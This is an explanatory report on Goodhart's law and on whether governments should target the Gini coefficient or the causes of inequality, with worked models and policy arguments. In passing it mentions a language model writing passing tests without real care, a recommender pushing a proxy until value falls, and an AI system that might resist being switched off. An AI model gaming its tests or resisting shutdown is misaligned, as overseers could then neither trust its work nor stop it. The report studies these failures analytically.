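# Targeting a Summary Statistic Such as Inequality Without Treating Its Causes

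## Proxies, targets and the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is the most common measure of income inequality. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to nearly 1, where one person has all of it. Many separate things can raise it, including a lack of competition between firms, unequal schools and inherited wealth. Suppose a country's coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.30 over ten years. We can't tell from the fall alone whether the country fixed any of the causes. New employers may have ended the hold of a few large firms that underpaid their workers. But the coefficient could fall just as far if those firms kept underpaying their workers while the government taxed the owners and gave the money to the workers.

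Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a government should target the Gini coefficient itself or the causes of inequality. Doctors face a similar choice when they treat a cholesterol reading, as do engineers when they train an AI system to raise a score.

In this report, the *goal* is what someone wants to achieve, such as less harm from poverty or domination. Such goals are hard to measure, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. An *index* is a proxy that sums up many people or many causes in one number, as the Gini coefficient does. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone tries to change it or is rewarded for changing it. A *cause* is a process that raises the index, such as monopoly pricing or unequal schooling. A *lever* is an action that can change one or more causes, such as a tax or a drug.

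### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about targets came from British monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) and broad money (M3, which also includes deposits that pay interest). The Bank concluded that if people reliably held less money when interest rates rose, it could control the money supply with interest rates alone and give up the direct limits on bank lending that had applied, more or less continuously, since 1939.

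It gave them up in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew much faster than the equation implied, even as interest rates climbed to 13 per cent. In *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, the historian Duncan Needham (2011) writes that the Bank's equations were "spectacularly wrong in 1972". Other countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had picked as its guide. In Britain that was M3, while the equation for M1 went on working.

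Goodhart turned this into a quip for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. His paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (republished in 1984), dealt with the unhappy experience of running the 1971 system. The quip was that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In a later note, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

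Most people now know the law from a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim differs from Goodhart's, which concerns a relation between quantities, with money on one side and incomes and interest rates on the other. He predicted that this relation would weaken when a government relied on it for control, even though the money statistics themselves could remain accurate. Strathern's version is about whether a single quantity remains a good measure, and readers tend to take it as a remark about people who manipulate their figures. Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that the word "gaming" does not appear in Goodhart's original. The press had blurred the point well before Strathern did. The Spectator's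 *Lawgiver returns* (1986) credits Goodhart with the lesson that a statistic, once used for control, will "give you false readings".

Strathern's wording is closer to a law that the social scientist Donald Campbell stated independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), apparently first. Campbell held that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort what they meant it to monitor. For inequality, it helps to distinguish this corruption from a breakdown in the indicator's correlations. A finance ministry can have honest income statistics and no cheating, and still find that a low Gini coefficient no longer goes along with the things it used to.

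### Four ways a proxy fails

By his own account, Goodhart made an observation without analysing it more deeply. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, later separated four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, adversarial and causal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them definitions and simple models. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws on this division to distinguish a proxy's harmless drift from optimisation directed at the gap between proxy and goal.

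Regressional failure comes from noise alone. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error, choosing the cases with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky errors. For example, if half the variation in scores on an entrance test reflects ability and half reflects luck, applicants who score 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in ability. Every imperfect proxy has this defect, but it is mild, since choosing high scorers still beats choosing at random. Regressional failure may explain some of the trouble with money targets. Central banks tended to choose the aggregate with the steadiest record, and the best record in any set usually owes something to luck. But if luck were the whole explanation, the chosen aggregate should have become about as steady as the others, and it was usually the worst.

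Extremal failure occurs when pushing a proxy higher takes it outside the range in which anyone observed its relation to the target. For example, a wind gauge may track storm damage well up to the speed it was designed for, but read too low beyond that. Someone who uses records of ordinary winds to predict damage at the windiest sites will then be badly wrong. The same error occurs when someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve and extends it a long way.

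Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. Hood and Piotrowska describe a possibly apocryphal 1950s cartoon in the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*, in which a nail factory meets a production target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. They also cite real hospitals that blurred the line between admitting a patient and starting treatment to meet waiting-time targets. The authority that set the target is sometimes complicit. Goodhart observes that officials who want to claim a success have a reason to overlook manipulation when they see it.

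### Correlation and intervention

Causal failure occurs when someone acts on a proxy, or on something connected with it, and the action itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. The puzzle about the falling Gini coefficient is an example.

Manheim gives the example of class attendance. Suppose that in past data, students who attend more also learn more, because those interested in the subject both turn up and study. A university that selects on this proxy, by admitting applicants with good attendance records, will get good learners. A university that relies on the same correlation but intervenes on the proxy, by penalising absence, will get fuller rooms but may have gained nothing if the extra students sleep through the class.

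A small model makes the difference exact. Let X be a student's interest, let attendance be M = X + u and let learning be G = X + v, where X, u and v are independent and have equal variance. In the data, students with one more unit of attendance have on average half a unit more learning, because half of the variance in attendance comes from interest. If the university forces attendance up by one unit without changing interest, learning does not change. If a better teacher raises interest by one unit, attendance and learning both rise by one unit. One more unit of attendance can therefore go with half a unit more learning, no more, or a full unit more, depending on what caused it, and past data on M and G alone cannot show which of these a policy will produce.

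Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which an intervention can act. The crudest intervention sets the metric directly, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. Another acts on something between the goal and the metric. Ill people visit doctors and doctors record illness, so closing clinics lowers the count of illness without curing anyone. The third acts on a cause that the metric and the goal share. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests may both improve, but a pupil's score on one will then predict the other less well, because part of what linked the scores no longer varies between pupils.

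In software, unit tests (small programs that check whether other code works) tend to accompany good code because careful developers write them. A language model told to add tests can write passing ones without that care, so *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes tests as a symptom of good code rather than a cause.

A planner can understand a past relation correctly and still change it by acting on it. For example, a planner may know exactly how wind speed varies across a region, fill the best valley with windmills, and find that the windmills have slowed the wind.

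Something similar happened to the British money equation, according to *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014). Before 1971 a cartel of the main banks fixed the interest rates on loans and deposits. The gap between the two rates was therefore constant throughout the data, and a regression cannot detect the effect of something that never varies. The 1971 reform abolished the cartel and the lending limits. Banks began to compete for deposits, and the gap narrowed. At times it turned negative, so a firm could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. Loans and deposits grew together, and during six months of 1973 M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent. The old relation had been real, but it depended on the cartel.

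Goodhart maintains that much of this growth was artificial and meant little for the real economy. He is defending his own equation, and critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy. Inflation later peaked above 25 per cent, and he concedes that monetary factors fed an unsustainable boom. In his favour, he had warned inside the Bank in February 1971 that M3 would mislead after the reform and that M1 would be the safer guide, and M1 did stay close to expectations.

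The lesson applies fairly directly to inequality. If countries with low Gini coefficients tended to have strong competition between firms, a government that lowered its own coefficient through taxes and transfers would have no reason to expect more competition. The policy might still do a lot of good if the harm the government cares about comes from low incomes themselves, and an index can be a good target under some conditions.

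### Calculating the Gini coefficient

The coefficient is the average gap between pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. In symbols, for n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ and mean μ,

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair, including each person paired with themselves.

If five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, their mean income is 40. The poorest person's gaps to the other four are 10, 20, 30 and 90. The second-poorest adds gaps of 10, 20 and 80, the third adds 10 and 70, and the two richest are 60 apart. These ten gaps sum to 400. There are 25 ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. Each gap appears in two of them, for a total of 800, and the five self-pairs add nothing. The average gap is 800/25 = 32, and dividing it by twice the mean gives a Gini coefficient of 32/80 = 0.40.

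The repeats change the result noticeably in a group this small. Averaging over only the ten distinct pairs would give 0.50, though in a population of millions the two methods agree. The repeats are also why the maximum is only "nearly" 1. If one of the five had everything, the coefficient would be 0.80, and for n people the maximum is 1 − 1/n.

The Gini coefficient leaves out a lot of information, including who has which income. If the person with an income of 10 and the person with an income of 100 trade places every year, the coefficient stays at 0.40, just as it would if the same person were poor for life.

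The Gini coefficient doesn't show where the gaps between incomes lie, either. Four people on 20 and one on 120 also give 0.40, and so do incomes of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Both groups have a mean of 40, but only the second includes someone with no income. Real countries differ in this way too. Schröder (2015), in *Mythical Measures*, reports a comparison by the economist Anthony Atkinson in which Britain was more equal than West Germany by the Gini coefficient, although incomes in the poorer half of the population were closer to equality in West Germany.

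The formula also weights transfers in a way that few people would deliberately choose. In the original group of five, moving 5 from the richest person to the second richest lowers the coefficient to 0.39, and so does moving 5 from the second poorest to the poorest. The effect depends on how many places apart the two people are in the ranking, not on how poor the recipient is. In a real country, most people have incomes near the middle, so a transfer across a given income gap spans more places in the ranking there. This is why the coefficient typically gives most weight to transfers near the centre, as Atkinson found. He doubted that this matched what most people value, and Schröder concludes that the coefficient appears neutral but contains a moral judgement.

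The coefficient also doesn't show why incomes differ. Suppose the person on 100 is the only employer in town and underpays the other four. The government could tax the employer by 20 and give each worker 5, making the incomes 15, 25, 35, 45 and 80. The ten gaps would then sum to 300, and the coefficient would fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Alternatively, a rival employer from the next town could start hiring, raising each worker's wage by 5 and cutting the first employer's profit by 20. Each person would have the same income in both cases, so every index computed from those incomes would be the same. But if a later government repealed the tax and the payments in the first case, the coefficient would return to 0.40.

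## When lowering an index also lowers the harm behind it

A government that tries to lower an index will tend to work on the causes that are easiest to change, which may not be the ones that do the harm. It can still do a lot of good if changing the easy causes also changes the harmful ones. An illustrative model with two causes makes this exact, though its numbers don't describe any real country.

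### Two causes and one budget

Suppose income inequality has two causes. Large employers underpay their workers (c₁), and people with scarce skills earn high salaries (c₂). In this example the index is c₁ + c₂, although the real Gini coefficient isn't a simple sum of its causes. Only underpayment is harmful, and the harm is 3 × c₁. If both causes start at 20, the index is 40 and the harm is 60.

Cutting cause i by an amount x costs kᵢx²/2, so the first small cut is cheap and each further cut of the same size costs more. The cost rises faster when kᵢ is larger. The government has a fixed budget of 50.

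If k₁ and k₂ are both 1, a government that targets the index will spend 25 on each cause, because with any other split it could lower the index further by moving money to the cause it had cut less. Each cause then falls by 7.1, and harm falls by 21.2. A government that targeted harm would spend all 50 on underpayment, lowering it by 10 and harm by 30. Targeting the index therefore achieves 71% of the largest possible reduction in harm.

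Now suppose underpayment is 25 times as costly to change (k₁ = 25, k₂ = 1), perhaps because large employers fight every case in court. A government that targets the index will spend about 96% of its money on lowering high salaries. The index falls by 10.2, but harm falls by only 1.2. If the government spent everything on reducing underpayment, the index would fall by just 2 and harm would fall by 6. Anyone judging by the index would think the first policy five times as successful as the second, although it reduces harm by only 20% as much.

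The same calculation works for any weights. Let wᵢ be the fall in the index when the government cuts cause i by one unit, and let hᵢ be the fall in harm. The last unit cut from cause i costs kᵢxᵢ, so a government that targets the index spreads its budget until kᵢxᵢ/wᵢ is the same for every cause. Its cuts are therefore proportional to wᵢ/kᵢ. By the same reasoning, a government that targets harm makes cuts proportional to hᵢ/kᵢ. Scaling both plans to the same budget, and dividing the harm reduction from the first by that from the second, gives

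share = Σ(hᵢwᵢ/kᵢ) / √(Σ(hᵢ²/kᵢ) × Σ(wᵢ²/kᵢ)).

This is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one for the index weights and one for the harm weights, with each product divided by kᵢ. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. In the example with costly underpayment, the numerator is 3/25 = 0.12 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 1.04) = 0.61, so the cosine is 0.20.

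The share can be negative if the second cause does some good. For example, high salaries for surgeons may persuade more people to train as surgeons. If each unit of c₂ prevents half a unit of harm, its weight is −0.5. With k₁ = 25, the policy that targets the index still removes 1.2 units of harm by reducing underpayment, but it adds 4.9 by reducing high salaries. Harm rises by 3.7 while the index falls by 10.2. With equal costs, harm would fall by 17.7. The policy increases harm when underpayment is more than six times as costly to change as high salaries, because a unit of underpayment does six times as much harm as a unit of high salaries prevents.

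### Baker's measure of alignment

The cosine comes from research on bonuses. Employers often can't measure what a worker adds to the firm, so they pay for something easier to check, and workers then favour the tasks that raise it. George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) compares two lists of weights: how much each task adds to the firm's value, and how much it adds to the performance measure. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) uses Baker's cosine of the angle between these lists to define a measure's congruence, or alignment, with what the employer wants.

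*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) considers a case in which a worker has two tasks and only the first is valuable, but the measure counts both equally. Apart from scale, these weights are the same as in the two-cause model, and with equal costs the cosine is again 0.71. The employer's problem is slightly different because the employer has no fixed budget and can decide how much effort to buy.

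Suppose one unit of the first task is worth 1 to the firm, and effort a on either task costs the worker a²/2. If the employer could pay for the first task alone, the worker would do one unit of it, producing a value of 1 at a cost of 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2. With the distorted measure, the employer does best by halving the bonus. The worker then does half a unit of each task, producing a value of 1/2 at a cost of 1/4, for a net gain of 1/4. This is half of the best possible gain, and one half is the square of 0.71. In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) shows that this share is generally the squared cosine when the employer sets the bonus optimally and nobody minds risk.

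The employer halves the bonus because part of any effort it buys will be wasted. In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) give the general rule that, other things equal, the best bonus is proportional to the cosine. A government with a poorly aligned index has a similar reason to spend less on lowering it.

Baker's formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Thiele allows difficulty to vary and finds that workers put effort into each task in proportion to its weight in the measure divided by its difficulty, the same rule that the index-targeting government follows. So the same measure can suit one worker or government and not another. The index and the harms were identical in the first two examples, and the share fell from 71% to 20% only because one government found underpayment harder to change. A country with a strong competition authority could do well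 with a target that would work badly for its neighbour.

When pay also depends on luck and workers dislike risk, even a perfectly aligned measure may not be the best one. Schnedler (2006) proves in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* that perfect alignment is always better than the alternatives with the same signal-to-noise ratio only if all tasks are equally difficult and independent of one another. Otherwise the employer may prefer a measure that favours the easier tasks, because it exposes the worker to less risk for a given amount of effort. This could matter to a government that pays its officials by results. In the two-cause model nobody bears any risk, and an index with the same relative weights as the harm always achieves 100%.

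### Linked causes

Budde also considers an example in which, as in Gibbons's, only the first task is valuable and the measure counts both, but doing more of either task makes the other easier. The distorted measure then achieves three quarters of the best possible net gain instead of half. Some of the effort on the second task is no longer wasted, so even an employer who cared only about the first would want the worker to do some of both.

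Causes of inequality could be linked more directly. Suppose people with high salaries fund lobbying against competition law, so that taxing them also makes it harder for large employers to underpay. Each unit the government cuts from c₂ then lowers c₁ by r. This lowers the index by 1 + r and harm by 3r, whereas without the link it would not lower harm.

In the earlier hard case, k₁ = 25, k₂ = 1 and harm is 3 × c₁. If r = 0.1, the numerator is 3/25 + 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.45 and the denominator is √(0.45 × 1.25) = 0.75. The share is 60%, three times what it was without the link. If r = 0.5, the share is 97%.

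| Case | Fall in index | Fall in harm | Best possible fall in harm | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, no link | 14.1 | 21.2 | 30.0 | 71% |
| Underpayment 25 times as costly, no link | 10.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 20% |
| Same costs, high salaries do some good | 10.2 | −3.7 (harm rises) | 7.8 | −48% |
| Same costs, only underpayment matters, r = 0.1 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 60% |
| Same costs, only underpayment matters, r = 0.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 97% |

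With r = 0.5, a government that cared only about underpayment would spend 86% of its budget on high salaries, because the indirect route is much cheaper. A government that cared only about the index would do almost the same thing. Linked causes justify a blunt target because they bring the actions that lower the index close to those that lower the harm.

Lowering the index can also raise the harm. If taxing high salaries led employers to underpay their other workers a little more, r would be negative. At r = −0.1, the policy that targets the index would raise harm by 1.6. When the harmful cause is this hard to change directly, a small error in estimating r can change whether the policy helps.

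The value of r describes what happens to c₁ when someone acts on c₂. We can't estimate it just by checking whether countries with less of one cause also have less of the other, because a correlation doesn't establish the effect of acting on a cause, as with class attendance and learning. If the two causes occur together only because weak trade unions allow both, taxing high salaries won't reduce underpayment, and the share will be 20%.

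Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the same confusion about bonuses. A company's earnings and its share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But if managers receive bonuses for this year's earnings, they may neglect long-term investment, which the share price reflects but this year's earnings don't. A good performance measure leads people to do valuable things, whether or not it correlates highly with value.

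To learn r, someone has to change the second cause, or find a case where a government did, and see what happens to the first. Medical researchers do something similar when they test whether a drug that improves a blood reading also prevents illness. The result applies only to the policy tested. A tax on high incomes might weaken a lobby that a cap on surgeons' pay would not affect, even if both policies cut c₂ by the same amount.

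### Pushing a proxy to its limit

In the two-cause model, the size of the budget does not affect the share. If the government doubles its spending, every cut doubles too, so a policy that reduces harm at first keeps reducing it, at least until one of the causes reaches zero. Many real policies help for a while and then start to do harm. To explain this over-optimisation, a model must include trade-offs that get worse as the policy continues.

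*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a problem with AI systems that is close to the employer's, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also notes. A person wants a robot to improve the world, which has several features the person values. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. The person can't list every feature, so they give the robot a proxy that leaves out at least one, and the robot raises the proxy for as long as it can.

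Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the robot's process of raising the proxy settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, so the process would not have finished. They also point out that the final state need not be bad, since the omitted features might not matter much.

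Their main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and that resources allow is compact, ignoring the lower limits on features. Compact here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either requires too many resources or is worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, the robot will eventually push value down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee. Under some further assumptions, the condition holds if each feature yields less and less value per unit of resources as it grows.

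"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and all four compete for users' limited attention. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

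### Neth's objection

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that proxies often fail in this way but thinks the theorem gives the wrong account of when they do. His example has two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is therefore x alone, maximising it drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, where 2ˣ is 19.

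Whether this lowers total value depends on the starting point. Value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off only because y can't go below 0. If y could fall to −10, the same process would end with x at 4.32 and a total value of −5.68. Compared with stopping at 0, that gives up ten units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness. The theorem establishes that proxies are dangerous when omitted features can fall very far, which may not be possible in a given case.

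Neth also finds the condition too demanding, because no measure of value with a lowest point can satisfy it. Someone might think there is a limit to how bad things can get and still rank every state as before. Maximising x would lead to the same disappointing state, but the theorem would no longer apply.

He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state, because it pushes all the omitted features to their minimum. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then make things worse than they are today. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, because the best state has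 y at 3.32. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2), because the best state without beauty is worth 4.25.

Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states as better or worse, not exact amounts of value. But once we know that the omitted features will fall to their minimum, it comes close to restating the conclusion. It helps by directing attention to the right question, which is whether losing the omitted features altogether would be worse than the present situation. Neth thinks the answer is usually yes, because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded, but a crude target is easier to defend when the starting point is very bad.

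The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on average income, so a country where everyone is equally destitute scores 0. Few people would choose that country over one with a tolerable economy. If equality and average income compete for the same resources, a government that cared only about the coefficient would keep giving up income as long as doing so increased equality. However, no government has that much control or persistence, and this argument describes only where the process ends. It doesn't show how far a country could lower its coefficient before the damage began.

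They also don't cover every kind of proxy. Neth distinguishes a proxy that leaves features out from one that includes the right features with the wrong weights. The index in the two-cause model is the second kind because it counts both causes but gives too much weight to high salaries. A real inequality index can have both faults, but the cosine deals only with the weights.

The example helps to explain why a correlation can disappear when someone tries to raise one of the correlated quantities. If three countries have happiness and beauty at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), each dividing its resources evenly, the two are perfectly correlated because richer countries have more of both. But once a country has used all its resources, it can raise happiness only by lowering beauty. Neth suggests that such losses in the features a proxy omits are one reason why it can track value well in past data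 and stop doing so when someone maximises it.

### The cost of using a proxy

Even a proxy that fails may be worth using if the alternative takes a lot of resources. Neth measures the loss in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative figure means a gain. Discovering and pursuing true value is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.4 in value. If it would use up more, the proxy is the better choice, although doing nothing may be better still when the actual loss is positive.

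In the two-cause model, ideal proxy loss is the most that a government can gain by finding out which cause does the harm. When underpayment is 25 times as costly to change and the causes are not linked, the best policy reduces harm by 6 units and the policy that targets the index reduces it by 1.2, so the information is worth up to 4.8 units of harm. With r = 0.5, it is worth at most 0.5. Strong links between causes therefore make it less important to know which one does the harm, but the government first has to know about the links.

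### Changing the proxy or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several ways to prevent over-optimisation. One is to forbid the robot to change any feature that the proxy omits. Every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in value, but the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this would be hard.

Another is to keep changing the proxy. In the earlier example, suppose the robot starts at (2, 2) and raises x without changing y until resources run out at (4, 2). Value rises from 4 to 6. From there the robot can raise x only by lowering y, and value drops towards 4.25. But each further unit of a feature takes more resources than the last, so at (4, 2) a small amount of resources produces four times as much y as x. If the person now made y the proxy, the robot would move resources from x to y, and value would rise towards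 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy built at each step from the features with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources will lead to the best possible state, if the robot holds all the other features constant.

Neth objects that this assumes too much. The person must be able to measure any feature that might need to enter the proxy and know how much each contributes to true value. Someone with all that information would hardly need a proxy. A weaker version guarantees improvement but not the best state. The robot doesn't have to hold the other features constant, but it must never waste resources and must work slowly enough for the person to react. Neth thinks using several proxies at once also helps, but they may all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

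He is more sympathetic to a modest rule he calls "chill optimization", which is to choose the best proxy available, pursue it until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. Engineers use a similar rule when they stop training an AI system early. On the path just described, the rule would stop the robot near (4, 2), with a value of about 6, which is short of the best state but well above 4.25. The rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, because a bad proxy can do harm from the first step.

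The rule requires much less knowledge, because the person only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse overall. Even that can be hard to tell if the damage appears slowly or falls on something nobody measures. The rule also requires that someone be able to stop. Laws and institutions may keep a government working towards a target that has plainly failed, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

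It may also be unclear why things are getting worse. In Neth's model, pursuing the proxy causes every change, but in practice other events cause changes too. If a recession begins while a government is lowering its Gini coefficient, wages may fall for reasons unrelated to the policy. A government that followed the rule would then abandon a policy that was protecting the people it was meant to help.

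## The case for treating the causes of inequality one by one

If a government knew which causes of inequality did the harm, it could ignore the Gini coefficient and work on those causes. In the two-cause model, this plan never does worse than lowering the Gini coefficient, and it can do much better. Writers who agree about very little else recommend it for real countries, and they tend to describe inequality as a symptom.

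The economist Suresh Naidu, in *Problems against Symptoms*, argues from the left for treating the causes one by one. He quotes Strathern's version of Goodhart's law and suspects that it now applies to the distribution of income. An economist who wants to reduce income inequality may recommend guest-worker schemes (which admit foreigners for temporary jobs), means-tested transfers (which go only to people with little money), or subsidies to private payrolls. Naidu accepts that all of these may reduce inequality, but objects that they do little about the power some people have over others.

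Naidu wants what he calls economic democracy. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he counts people as free only if nobody can take away what matters to them on a whim. A well-paid worker with a kind manager is still unfree in this sense if the manager could ruin her life tomorrow. Naidu suggests surveying people about how miserable their boss could make them if he or she were a total jerk. He expects a society with little of this power to have fairly equal incomes as a by-product.

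The free-market economist John Cochrane argues in *Why and How We Care About Inequality* that attacking inequality in general is like deciding that medicine consists of reducing fevers. He imagines a sack of money blowing into a room, where some people get $100 and others get $10. Anyone who thinks inequality itself is the problem should want to refuse the gift, and Cochrane finds that position hard to defend. He thinks the word "inequality" covers several unrelated problems. Skilled workers earn a growing premium because bad schools and limits on skilled immigration keep them scarce. Some poor Americans are trapped by addiction and prison records, and well-connected firms get favours from the state. He would fix each of these for its own sake.

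Paul Graham (2016) co-founded Y Combinator, a company that helps people start technology firms, and he thinks his work increases inequality because successful founders get rich. He argues that inequality is a single measure with many causes, some bad, like tax loopholes, and some good, like Larry Page and Sergey Brin starting Google. He cites a Silicon Valley saying, "you make what you measure". A university president who tries to raise the graduation rate will probably succeed, but students may learn less if the president does it by making classes easier. Similarly, a country that made it impossible to get rich by starting a company would lower its Gini coefficient, but it would lose its founders to other countries.

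### Conflicting lists of causes

These writers disagree, however, about what the causes are. Naidu's main remedy is stronger unions. He would ban firms from replacing strikers, allow workers to strike in support of one another and greatly increase the fines for intimidating union organisers. Cochrane attributes the skill premium to bad schools, and blames teachers' unions for those schools. He thinks that strengthening these unions increases inequality, and that minimum wages do too. A government could not follow both men's advice on labour law, although Naidu concedes that narrow unions, especially in the public sector, often ignore the costs they impose on other workers.

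Naidu and Cochrane both think that money corrupts politics, but they disagree about the cause. Naidu describes a loop in which income inequality produces policies that favour the rich, which produce more inequality. Cochrane thinks the cause is the power of the state. If officials have favours to hand out, people will get rich by lobbying for them, and higher taxes will increase the demand for loopholes. He therefore wants a smaller state with simple, flat and low taxes. Graham is less worried than either, because he thinks people no longer need to buy politicians to get rich.

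Graham sees honestly made fortunes as the part of inequality that a country should learn to live with. Naidu objects even to rightfully earned fortunes if they let a few buyers determine what an economy produces.

Graham also predicts that driven people who can no longer get rich in finance or by lobbying will start companies rather than settle for ordinary salaries. Some will end up richer than before, he argues, because there is a limit to what anyone can take from others. In the two-cause model, cutting the harmful cause would then increase the harmless one. Harm would fall while the index stayed the same or rose, and a government judging the policy by the index would abandon it even though it was working. Graham gives no data on how many people would switch, so this is only a possibility.

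### How a job subsidy can strengthen an employer

Naidu claims that a policy can raise a poor worker's income while making the worker less free. Many employers pay more than their workers could get elsewhere, because people with something to lose work harder when nobody is watching. Economists call the difference an employment rent. A worker who loses the job loses the rent, so the employer can use the threat of dismissal to get other things, such as unwanted overtime or silence about an injury. Naidu's example is the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to people with low earnings. People without earnings don't get it, so it raises the rent by increasing what a worker loses by being out of work.

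Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, give a condition that makes the mechanism exact for one kind of obedience, voting as a landlord wishes. Let R be the rent, p the price that a political party would pay a worker for his vote, and σ the value he puts on voting for the party he prefers. A worker who leaves the estate gives up R but can have p and σ. The landlord can therefore control his vote if

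R ≥ p + σ.

Suppose a farm worker earns 16 on an estate and could earn 12 elsewhere, so R is 4. If p is 2 and σ is 3, R is less than their sum of 5, and he would rather leave than vote as the landlord tells him. If the government then pays every estate worker 2, R rises to 6, and he votes as he is told. The subsidy narrows the income gap between him and the landlord, but it also gives the landlord control of his vote.

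If the government instead paid 2 to everyone, employed or not, R would stay at 4. Naidu therefore favours unconditional income grants, along with public jobs and tight labour markets, which make dismissal less frightening. But a means-tested payment that goes mainly to people out of work would lower R and weaken the employer. Naidu's list of suspect policies thus includes some that strengthen the threat of dismissal and others that may reduce it.

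The effect of a real subsidy could also be smaller than in the example. The landlord might capture the subsidy by cutting the wage by 2, which would make the threat no stronger and the worker no richer. A worker also keeps a tax credit after changing jobs, so someone who can find work within a week loses very little of it. Naidu says only that such policies "could increase" employers' power.

### The secret ballot in Chile

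His evidence that employers use job rents in this way comes from rural Chile, where permanent workers called *inquilinos* lived on large estates. They had better conditions than migrant labourers, so expulsion was a serious threat. Until 1958 each political party printed its own ballot papers, and a voter had to ask for the paper of the party he wanted, which let the landlord find out his choice. Landlords often handed their workers the ballot they wanted cast and drove them to the polls. A law of 31 May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot.

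*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) compared elections before and after the law in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, leaving out those where census and electoral boundaries might not match. If landlords had been controlling votes, support for the right-wing parties they favoured should have fallen most where inquilinos were most numerous. Between 1957 and 1965, the right's share of the vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median, and by 16.2 points in the others. The difference of 14.1 points is a rough estimate of the effect of landlords losing control over votes. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

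Baland and Robinson then allowed for fixed differences between municipalities. In 1957, municipalities whose ratio of inquilinos to voters was one standard deviation higher voted about 6 percentage points more for the right. By 1965 the relationship had vanished. The elections of 1949 and 1953 followed the same pattern as that of 1957, so the link was not already fading before the law. The main weakness is that nobody recorded how inquilinos voted, or even how many were registered. Registration was growing quickly at the time, and Baland and Robinson had to make assumptions about it. They tried several, and the result held, though it was weaker under the one they found least plausible.

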